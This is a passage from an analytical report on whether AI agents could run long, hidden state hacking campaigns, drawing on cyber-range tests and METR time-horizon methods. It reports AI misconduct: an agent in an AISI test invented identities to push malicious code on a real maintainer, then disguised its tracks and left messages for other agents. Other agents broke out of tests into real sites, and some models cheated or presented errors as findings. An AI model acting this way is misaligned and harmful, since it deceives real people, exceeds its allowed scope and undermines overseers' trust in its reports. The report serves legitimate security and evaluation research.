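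The June results also suggest that the threefold delay found in April is not typical. On the enterprise range, the April attacker needed more than 12 hours to finish against Opus 4.6, while every June run reached its decisive point within two or three hours. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers put different software around the model, and the two papers may define the end of an attack slightly differently.

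On the military range, the six-hour limit favours the defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have ended the same way, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating themselves. But the attacker that faced no defender in April also made little progress in some sessions, and it took over the whole network only in a session of more than 22 hours. A state operator who makes no progress one day can return later with a new tool or a different target. The ten defended runs are good evidence that an organisation can hold off this attacker for six hours.

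*Synthetic APTs* also argues that individuals can now act like known state groups, which would make the real groups harder to identify. When the attackers took control of the enterprise network, between 55 and 80% of the techniques they used also appeared in MITRE's catalogue entry for the group they were imitating. The claim about identification is the stronger of the two, because investigators rely partly on a group's usual methods, and an AI system can copy those from a public description.

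However, copying a group's methods for six hours involves much less than running its campaigns. One of the five profiles was APT29, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, which the US government holds responsible for the SolarWinds intrusion. That profile represented patience and stealth, and its runs ended the same way as the others. The experiment did not require choosing few victims or staying hidden, both of which the SolarWinds intrusion depended on.

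The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results. Several work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agents and the alias2-mini model, and others work for the company that sells the exercises. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the April results to promote alias2-mini to defence ministries and calls such protection "the Holy Grail". The papers are more candid than the advertising and report the model's failures on the enterprise network in detail. But a group with no commercial interest should repeat the tests, preferably with human defenders and a newer attacker.

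### The cost of defending

In the perfect defence of the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The attacker captured no flags, but a real company's staff and customers could not have used the servers either. The experiment counted only captured flags and compromised machines, so a defender could get full marks while making the network unusable.

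Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's NCSC, considers this kind of damage a central reason why defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His argument in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) starts from a remark by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes Chismon's argument that attackers usually know whether an action has worked. Automated systems do well when they get such a clear signal. Defenders may not get one, because a quiet night can mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder went unnoticed.

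The other difference is that mistakes tend to be more serious for defenders. An attacker often loses very little when an attack fails, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A repair might cut off staff who work from home, or a new rule might stop a company from taking orders. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He adds that company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a defensive mistake that does the same.

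Requiring human approval may make an AI defender too slow to stop an attack. In the experiments, an unopposed attacker captured its first flag within half an hour on the networks of 6 and 30 machines. If a manager needed an hour to approve each countermeasure, the attacker could capture a flag before the first one took effect, even if the AI spotted the attack immediately. An organisation could avoid this delay by letting the AI act without approval, but it would have to accept some accidents.

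Part of the answer may be to automate some actions sooner than others. According to Martin, NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting an employee's laptop affects one person and takes a minute to reverse. Shutting down a hospital's records system to stop an intruder might do more harm than the intruder would. An AI system could safely disconnect laptops on its own long before anyone should trust it to shut down a records system.

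*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence system that divides the work in a similar way. Fixed rules respond quickly to obvious signs of attack, while a language model looks for connections between subtler signs across machines and over time. In tests on live networks that combined office and industrial systems, the language model contained attacks that the fixed rules could not, without making the system worse at handling the attacks the rules already contained. The paper's measure of resilience also counts the damage the defence itself causes, weighted by how much it matters to the organisation. Defenders who cut off all 30 servers would lose much of their credit under that measure.

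Chismon still recommends using AI for defence, starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a programme that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and NCSC describe uses such as strengthening systems and improving threat detection. Staff can check much of that work before it affects anything. Chismon's warning applies most strongly to autonomous action on live systems, which he regards as an unsolved problem.

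Later events partly fit his prediction that AI-assisted attacks would grow while automated defence lagged. In September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, NCSC said AI-driven attacks had increased markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed much of the increase to widely available attack software and cheap AI models, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The rise therefore shows that poorly protected organisations face more attacks, but not how AI attackers would fare against a competent team.

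Chismon's contrast also depends on the attacker's goal. An intruder who wants to get into a system or break it gets a clear signal of success, but one who wants to stay for a year can't be sure of being unnoticed, because the staff may be quietly watching to find out more. For such an intruder, as for the defender, a mistake on a live system can have serious consequences and be hard to undo. AI's advantage in attack is therefore likely to be smallest in the long, hidden campaigns that state operators run.

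## Judgment, restraint and patience over long periods

An intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year makes many decisions that nobody confirms or corrects for months. Suppose an operator inside a foreign ministry's network finds a folder of draft treaty papers. The papers may be genuine, out of date or a decoy. Copying them tonight might alert the staff, but the operator might lose access by next month. The operator's government may already have the papers, or may want something else more. Technical skill gets the operator to the folder but is little help in deciding whether or when to copy the papers.

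All of these require judgment, as does holding back from a step that is possible but unwise. Patience needs separate treatment because software can wait far more cheaply than people can, whether or not it makes good decisions.

### Why automatic scoring misses judgment

Most decisions in a campaign have no flag to check them against, and their outcomes are a poor guide to their quality. A short test can therefore reward a habit that would probably expose the operator in a long campaign. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of alerting the staff each time an operator takes it. An operator who takes it once will probably go unnoticed, and a test that records only the outcome will count the decision as correct. After 20 uses, the chance of having stayed unnoticed is about 12% (0.9^20).

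Restraint is even harder to score because it produces no result to check. The SolarWinds operators left alone most of the organisations they could have entered, and they removed their own code before anyone found it. A scoring program that counted compromised organisations would have given them a higher score if they had entered more.

The same difficulty affects training. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Hacking puzzles are easy to check, so there is reason to expect models to improve faster at exploiting flaws than at deciding whether to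 exploit them.

An automatic score can also hide how a model reached its result. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*. A score based only on the final answer could have counted some of these cases as successes.

### Messy tasks and finished work

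METR is best known for measuring AI systems by the length of task they can complete. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work is less tidy, so in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) METR rated tasks on 16 features that make work "messy". Three of these are normal in an intrusion campaign: a mistake can be irreversible, the environment can change during the task, and an opponent can exploit poor choices.

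AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This is evidence against the idea that messiness sets a fixed limit on what agents can do. Few of the tasks were very messy, though, so the comparison provides little evidence about work as disorderly as an intrusion campaign.

METR later graded the same output in two ways. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed a sample as a project's maintainers would, and found none of it ready to use as written. The code often did its main job but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still gives this substantial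 drop between automatic and human grading as a reason not to read its measurements as forecasts of how AI would perform whole jobs.

Current models are far better programmers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between passing a check and doing the whole job is still relevant. A capable intruder who reaches a file server but leaves obvious traces has failed at the job, even though reaching the server is enough to pass a range's check.

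Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The researchers also tested models on work that can't be checked quickly and reliably. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review account. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

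Designing a useful evaluation is a demanding test of judgment, since the designer has to decide what is worth knowing and foresee how the result could mislead. It may be too demanding as a test of an intruder's judgment, because most people's first ideas for an evaluation would probably fail too, and an intruder rarely needs an original idea that impresses specialists. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on the tasks that are hard to score. Their results support the claim that judgment lags behind technical skill, but don't show that it has stopped improving.

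### What models do with a result

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks include planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Epoch marks the output against the standard it expects of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored an average of 65%. They warned that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone. The points may come from the easier parts of a task, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

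In one particularly relevant failure, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Setting the budget too low was an ordinary technical mistake, but the more serious error was that it did not check whether the surprising result came from its own set-up.

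An intruder constantly has to interpret ambiguous evidence. If a machine doesn't reply, it may be switched off, protected or busy, or the intruder's own tool may be broken. A wrong guess on a test range wastes some time, but in a campaign the intruder may base weeks of work on it, or wrongly report to a government that a target has no connection to a system.

In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review itself would not reliably fix these problems. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would,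 and Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

The November scores also suggest that judgment and technical skill can improve separately. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, but it averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The October and November rounds may not be fully comparable, and a rubric for office work covers more than judgment. Even so, comparing the two leading models by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in the quality of their finished work.

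### Guessing

Recognizing that a finding is wrong depends on judging the limits of one's own knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures part of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly at its highest effort setting in November 2026, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining.

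Of every 100 questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 59 and declined the other 41. The figure leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not an overall error rate.

Other leading models guess much less. In late October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A range that wide among strong models means that a model can be capable without guessing often. Developers can probably reduce guessing, and a state can avoid the worst of it by choosing its model carefully.

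The test measures what a model can recall, but a model inside a network can often check the facts directly. Each check in a monitored network is another chance for someone to notice the intrusion, so an operator needs to know which beliefs are too weak to act on and which checks are worth the risk. A model will skip checks it needs if it is confident in wrong beliefs, and will make too many if it doubts everything.

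### Restraint

An operator may hold back to avoid discovery or because the people in charge have set a limit. A government needs both kinds of restraint from the people who run its campaigns. An operator who attacks a target outside the plan may expose the whole operation and may also cause an unintended diplomatic crisis.

The best public evidence on AI systems comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, gave them internet access so they could fetch tools, and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

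| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

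The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. They caught the activity through general monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

The agents did not need to do any of this, because their task was to solve a puzzle inside a simulated network. Involving real people drew attention, broke the rules of a public website and ended the exercise. A human operator with the same assignment would probably have seen that deceiving strangers on the open internet was a poor way to do it, even without a rule against it.

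AISI's own mistakes explain part of the behaviour. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Neither fact fully accounts for what happened, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or whether it thought the people were part of the test.

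That uncertainty makes the incident weaker evidence about obedience, but it is still useful evidence about judgment, since an operator has to know where the target ends. A separate incident at Irregular that summer raises the same problem. The company had given a fictional target a name that happened to match a real website's, and a faulty set-up left the test connected to the internet. A model that had been told it had no internet access broke into the real site and used login details it found there. According to OpenAI, it had mistaken the site for part of the exercise. The mistake was understandable given what the model had been told, but it did not question those instructions when the evidence contradicted them.

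The AISI incident can also be read as a warning that models already have some of what a campaign needs. The Mythos 5 agent pursued its goal for an extended period, changed its approach when people resisted, and tried to cover its tracks. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and some later agents found and used what it had left. But it lacked a sense of when to stop. Such an agent could do a great deal of damage, but it would be a risky choice for an operation meant to stay secret for years.

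Newer models may be better in this respect. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released after these incidents, as significantly better at understanding what users intend and at limiting its own behaviour. It tested this with an evaluation based on another incident from July, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it concerns obedience to a legitimate user. A model can become better at following limits without learning when a step is imprudent, though better obedience would still help a state operator who wants a controllable tool.

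### Waiting and staying coherent

Software has an advantage over people in the simplest kind of patience because it does not get bored or tired and has no career reason to rush. A model uses no tokens between sessions, and a scaffold can restart it on any date. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents are so much cheaper and more patient than people that they could do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams ever do. Keeping access to a network for years, as Volt Typhoon did, probably takes a lot of this tedious work.

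Staying coherent for weeks is a different ability, because an agent working that long produces far more text than a model can consider at once and has to depend on summaries and notes. It must decide what will matter later, record it accurately and notice when a note is out of date. If it writes down a guess as a fact on day 3, it may still be acting on that guess on day 40, with no record of how uncertain it was. A long time horizon does not show that a model can avoid this mistake. METR explains that time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can keep working. METR also compares models with people who are new to a project, and they have much less background than an operator who has studied one network for years.

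The longest runs in the hacking tests described so far lasted about two days, so evidence on longer periods comes from other kinds of work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 in model usage, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

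That is impressive evidence of sustained work, and the agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones except the files they had left. But Carlini had put a lot of effort into automatic tests that checked whether each change worked. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before, and without the tests the agents might not have noticed. A hidden intruder has no similar test to show that something it did days earlier made the staff suspicious.

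An earlier experiment had less feedback of that kind. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with customers. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model lost money and at one point told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Nearly all its customers were employees, and when someone questioned its employee discounts, the model announced that it would end them but was offering discounts again within days. Each decision may have looked reasonable in its own conversation, but together they made no sense as a policy.

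More memory alone might not have solved the problem. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business over very long periods. Every model failed in some runs, for example because it misunderstood a delivery date or forgot an order and then strayed from the task. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up. These models date from early 2025, and later ones are much more reliable over long tasks. The experiments do not show how reliable a model has to be when one lapse in several months can end the operation.

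### Whether people can supply the judgment

A government's staff could make up for a model's poor judgment by making the decisions themselves and leaving the model only the technical work. People have enough time to make the decisions that most distinguished the documented campaigns, such as which hundred of SolarWinds' 18,000 exposed customers to enter.

In METR's small pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot compared people using two different assistants, so it does not measure what the people or the models could have done alone. It is some evidence that a better model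 can save skilled people time when results are easy to check, as running time is, but judgment matters least in that part of an intrusion.

Relying on people for judgment also slows the model down, and it may lose its foothold while waiting for approval. If it is allowed to act without approval, it needs judgment of its own.

The other problem is that the supervisors see only what the model reports. If it treats its own errors as findings, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch, or invents findings, as a Claude model sometimes did in a 2025 espionage campaign, a skilled person has to spend time checking the underlying record. Suppose each intrusion produces ten decisions a day that need human review, at six minutes each. One supervisor can then oversee eight intrusions in an eight-hour day, however many the AI could run at once. A state with plenty of trained staff could still gain a lot from this arrangement,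 but much less than you would expect from the cost of the model's tokens.

### How far office work can stand for intrusion

Most of this evidence concerns research, software and business, and a model that cannot design a good evaluation might still be excellent at espionage. Intruders get more immediate feedback than researchers on many small steps, such as whether a login worked. Developers have also put a great deal of effort into training models on security tasks. And an intelligence service might accept work that Epoch would send back, since a cluttered summary of a stolen document is still useful.

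Intrusion is harder in other ways too. A defender may plant false documents or let an intruder continue in order to watch them, whereas nobody at Epoch was trying to mislead the models. An intruder also may not learn of a mistake for months, while an office worker can usually correct one the next day.

The AISI and Irregular incidents are more relevant because the agents were hacking. In both, the agents had the technical means to act but misjudged where or against whom to use them. But both incidents happened in tests with faulty set-ups, and the models had no instruction to stay hidden. The incidents therefore don't show how the same models would behave if an experienced state team gave them a clear target, strict limits and a reason to be careful.

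## Whether task-length measures can be extended to campaigns

Hacking tests last hours and the campaigns that governments worry about last months, so a single scale for both would be useful. A possible scale is the time horizon, which expresses what a model can do in hours of expert work. Time horizons have grown so fast that forecasters now discuss when they will reach a month or a year. A horizon that long would be informative about intrusion campaigns only if a campaign that lasts months is a months-long task in the sense the measure uses.

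### From human timings to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in a paper now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task. It times them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

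METR then runs the model, usually six times per task, and records each run as a success or a failure. The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a human needs. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. METR estimates α and β from the model's results. A higher α means a better chance at every task length, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task length doubles.

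The last step is to read the horizon off the curve. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals 1.39.

In May 2026, AISI published an estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in AISI's collection of single-skill tests. Because log₂(16) is 4, this estimate means that α − 4β is 1.39 in METR's formula.

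An 80% horizon of 16 minutes fixes one point on the curve but not its steepness (β). Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.6. Then α is 3.79, the 50% horizon is about 79 minutes, and the model would complete about 17% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 1, the 50% horizon is about 42 minutes and the model would complete about 3% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to performance on much longer tasks.

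The 16 minutes measure how long people take, and METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry would benefit only on the tasks with mixed results.

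### Three estimates for hacking

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking in a self-funded project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which repeated the work in 2026 with ten security professionals. The Decoder summarises that study in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's estimates use its own tasks, which it grades from novice to expert level.

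| Study | Task sources | Human timings | Budget per attempt | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters (2025) | 552 tasks: three CTF collections and two sets of short command-line tasks | Mostly estimates made with AI help; first team's solving time for the 40 Cybench tasks | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTFs | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research (2026) | 291 tasks | A study with ten professionals | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 months since 2024 |
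| AISI (May 2026) | AISI's own single-skill tasks, up to 12 hours long | Timed experts for over a third; expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 8 months (November 2025 estimate); 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) |

The studies found fairly similar recent growth in the horizon, which doubled about every five or six months. AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its trend line, but it could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

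The two studies agree much less about the horizon itself. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus Research found a horizon of about three hours, roughly 30 times as long, for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in early 2026. At Lyptus's doubling rate, the horizon should have grown only about threefold between the two groups of models, so most of the difference must come from the tasks, timings and budgets.

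Peters had already suspected that the timings made the six-minute figure too low. The figure was about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software, and the human times for Cybench came from some of the fastest teams in the world. If an ordinary professional needs four hours for a puzzle that an elite team solves in one, a model that solves it gets credit for one hour or for four, depending on whose time the evaluator uses. The gap between hacking and software could also be partly real. Peters suggested that hacking gives a model weaker feedback than programming does, and that one wrong step can ruin an attempt.

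Peters made only one attempt per task with each model, and a small model, o4-mini, slightly outperformed larger ones, probably by chance. Models searched the web for published solutions several times before Peters restricted their access. Peters later pointed out that all the study's data on longer tasks came from CTFs, which cover only a small part of real offensive work.

Lyptus also found that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about 5.7 months. That is one doubling at the recent rate, so the best downloadable model would have about half the horizon of the best closed one. The gap matters for state operators, who may prefer a model they can run on their own computers and that no foreign company can monitor.

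### How the token budget changes the horizon

Apart from the choice of model, the token budget has the largest known effect on a hacking horizon. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on the same tasks rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular studied this effect by giving older and newer models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt on their private tests. Older models stopped benefiting fairly early because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from failures. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens.

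AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds five points, for example, the next five points take another 10 million tokens and the five after that take another 20 million. Each gain therefore costs more than the last, but attempts under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens were still cheap by a government's standards, at about $10 on average and never more than $60.

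AISI nevertheless keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens when it calculates horizons. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all. The cap also lets AISI compare this year's models with last year's under the same conditions, though AISI acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. This is a reasonable way to measure a trend, but it is less useful for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do today, since such an attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

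The budget effect may also be weaker outside hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest it may not hold for all software tasks. Evaluators therefore can't apply the same correction for a larger budget to every horizon.

### Where the measurements run out

A horizon is only measurable while the model fails some of the longer tasks. If it succeeds at every length in the collection, its success rate never falls to 80% or 50% within the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve beyond the data.

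AISI had almost reached that point by May 2026. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview had mastered all six tasks that would take eight hours or more, even with the cap. AISI had few human timings for those six tasks, although they largely determine the estimate of a long horizon.

METR had the same difficulty measuring long horizons, on a larger scale. In January, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that soon afterwards Claude Opus 4.6 got an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. By May, METR was warning that its older collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

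METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some of those capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. The human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the longest time horizons still depend partly on judgment. AISI calculated in May from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months counting Mythos Preview.

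ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

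The trend is more robust because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

Nguyen and Fithian also found a problem with the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and tested it on held-back data. Difficulty for models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The data do not extend to tasks that take several weeks, so nobody knows whether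 the curve has another flat or steep stretch there.

METR (2026) also found in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the top of its measurement range. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. A government can tolerate errors of this size when tracking how fast models are improving, but they matter more when it is judging whether a particular model can do a particular job, because that depends on the level of the horizon as well as its trend.

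### Months on the calendar and months of work

Peters wrote in 2025 that if the six-minute horizon doubled every five months, it could reach "a full week" in a little over five years. Peters also suggested that long intrusions and efforts to keep access would soon become routine if the trend held. A week could mean 40 hours of work or 168 hours on the calendar, a difference of about two doublings, or ten months at Peters's rate. For a campaign that lasts years, the choice of unit makes a far larger difference.

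METR (2026), a January note by an author of the original paper, measures horizons in working time, so a one-month horizon is 167 hours rather than the roughly 720 hours in a calendar month. The note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace, meaning work that one person would do in sequence. METR also requires a task to be a coherent unit that does not easily divide into independent pieces. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a model with a one-hour horizon would solve about half of the problems.

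This definition leaves out much of what makes a campaign long. The delay of up to two weeks in the SolarWinds code, for example, lengthened the campaign but added no labour to the task. Deciding how long to wait and checking afterwards what has changed do take work, but perhaps only a few hours. Defenders may also find the operators during the delay, and a measure based on hours of work cannot capture that risk.

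Having many targets can also make a campaign look longer than it is in METR's sense. Using one method against a thousand unconnected companies is close to METR's example of a thousand mathematics problems, because different people, or copies of one model, could each take one company. The pieces aren't fully independent, since one company that notices the attack can warn the rest, as happened with SolarWinds. Such warnings make the campaign riskier but don't make any piece of the work longer.

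Teamwork also complicates the measure. If ten specialists each spend 100 hours on an operation, they supply 1,000 hours of labour, but the longest sequence of dependent steps could take anywhere from 100 to nearly 1,000 hours. METR notes that most months-long work requires people to collaborate, while all its tasks are self-contained. None of them involves repeated exchanges with a person. So if a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could manage a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a human employee gets from a manager. A model that needed such feedback could replace an operator in an intrusion campaign but would still depend on much of the organisation behind that operator.

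A campaign is more than a series of short tasks. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. The multi-stage tests showed that an unfamiliar network is often like this. Over several months, an operator may learn which administrator checks the logs and which machines nobody uses. Later sessions build on that knowledge, even if each one is short.

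Suppose a campaign lasts 180 days, or 4,320 hours. Its operators work a combined two hours on each of 60 days, for a total of 120 hours of labour. The longest sequence in which each step depends on earlier ones takes 50 hours, and other people could do the remaining 70 hours of work at the same time. Only the 50 hours are comparable with METR's horizon. The public accounts of SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon give dates but not total hours worked, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

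Differing uses of the term "time horizon" add to the confusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it for the period over which an attacker pursues a harmful objective, including preparation. For hacking, it estimates that period from Mandiant's records of dwell time. The period matters, as the paper argues, because a patient attacker can wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. But it is measured in calendar time, so an attacker with a six-month horizon in this sense might need a model with a horizon of only a few hours in METR's sense.

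### Longer tasks and better timings

The most obvious way to extend the measure is to add longer tasks and time people on them. METR has done this more than once, and Peters planned something similar for hacking, using flaws from real software, several attempts per task and a professional's time estimates. This keeps the scale meaningful as it grows because each new task comes with evidence about human effort.

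The main obstacle is cost. METR calls both building tasks and timing people very expensive, and longer tasks cost more. If four people each spend a month on one task, that takes four months of skilled labour for one data point. People also give up, fall ill or fail for reasons unrelated to the task. METR leaves failed attempts out of its human times, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler included the failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

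Evaluators can save money by asking experts to estimate how long a task takes instead of timing people, and they often do. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's tasks use an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timing, and AISI uses estimates for almost two-thirds of its hacking tasks. Estimates allow much longer tasks, and their random errors largely cancel out across a large set of tasks.

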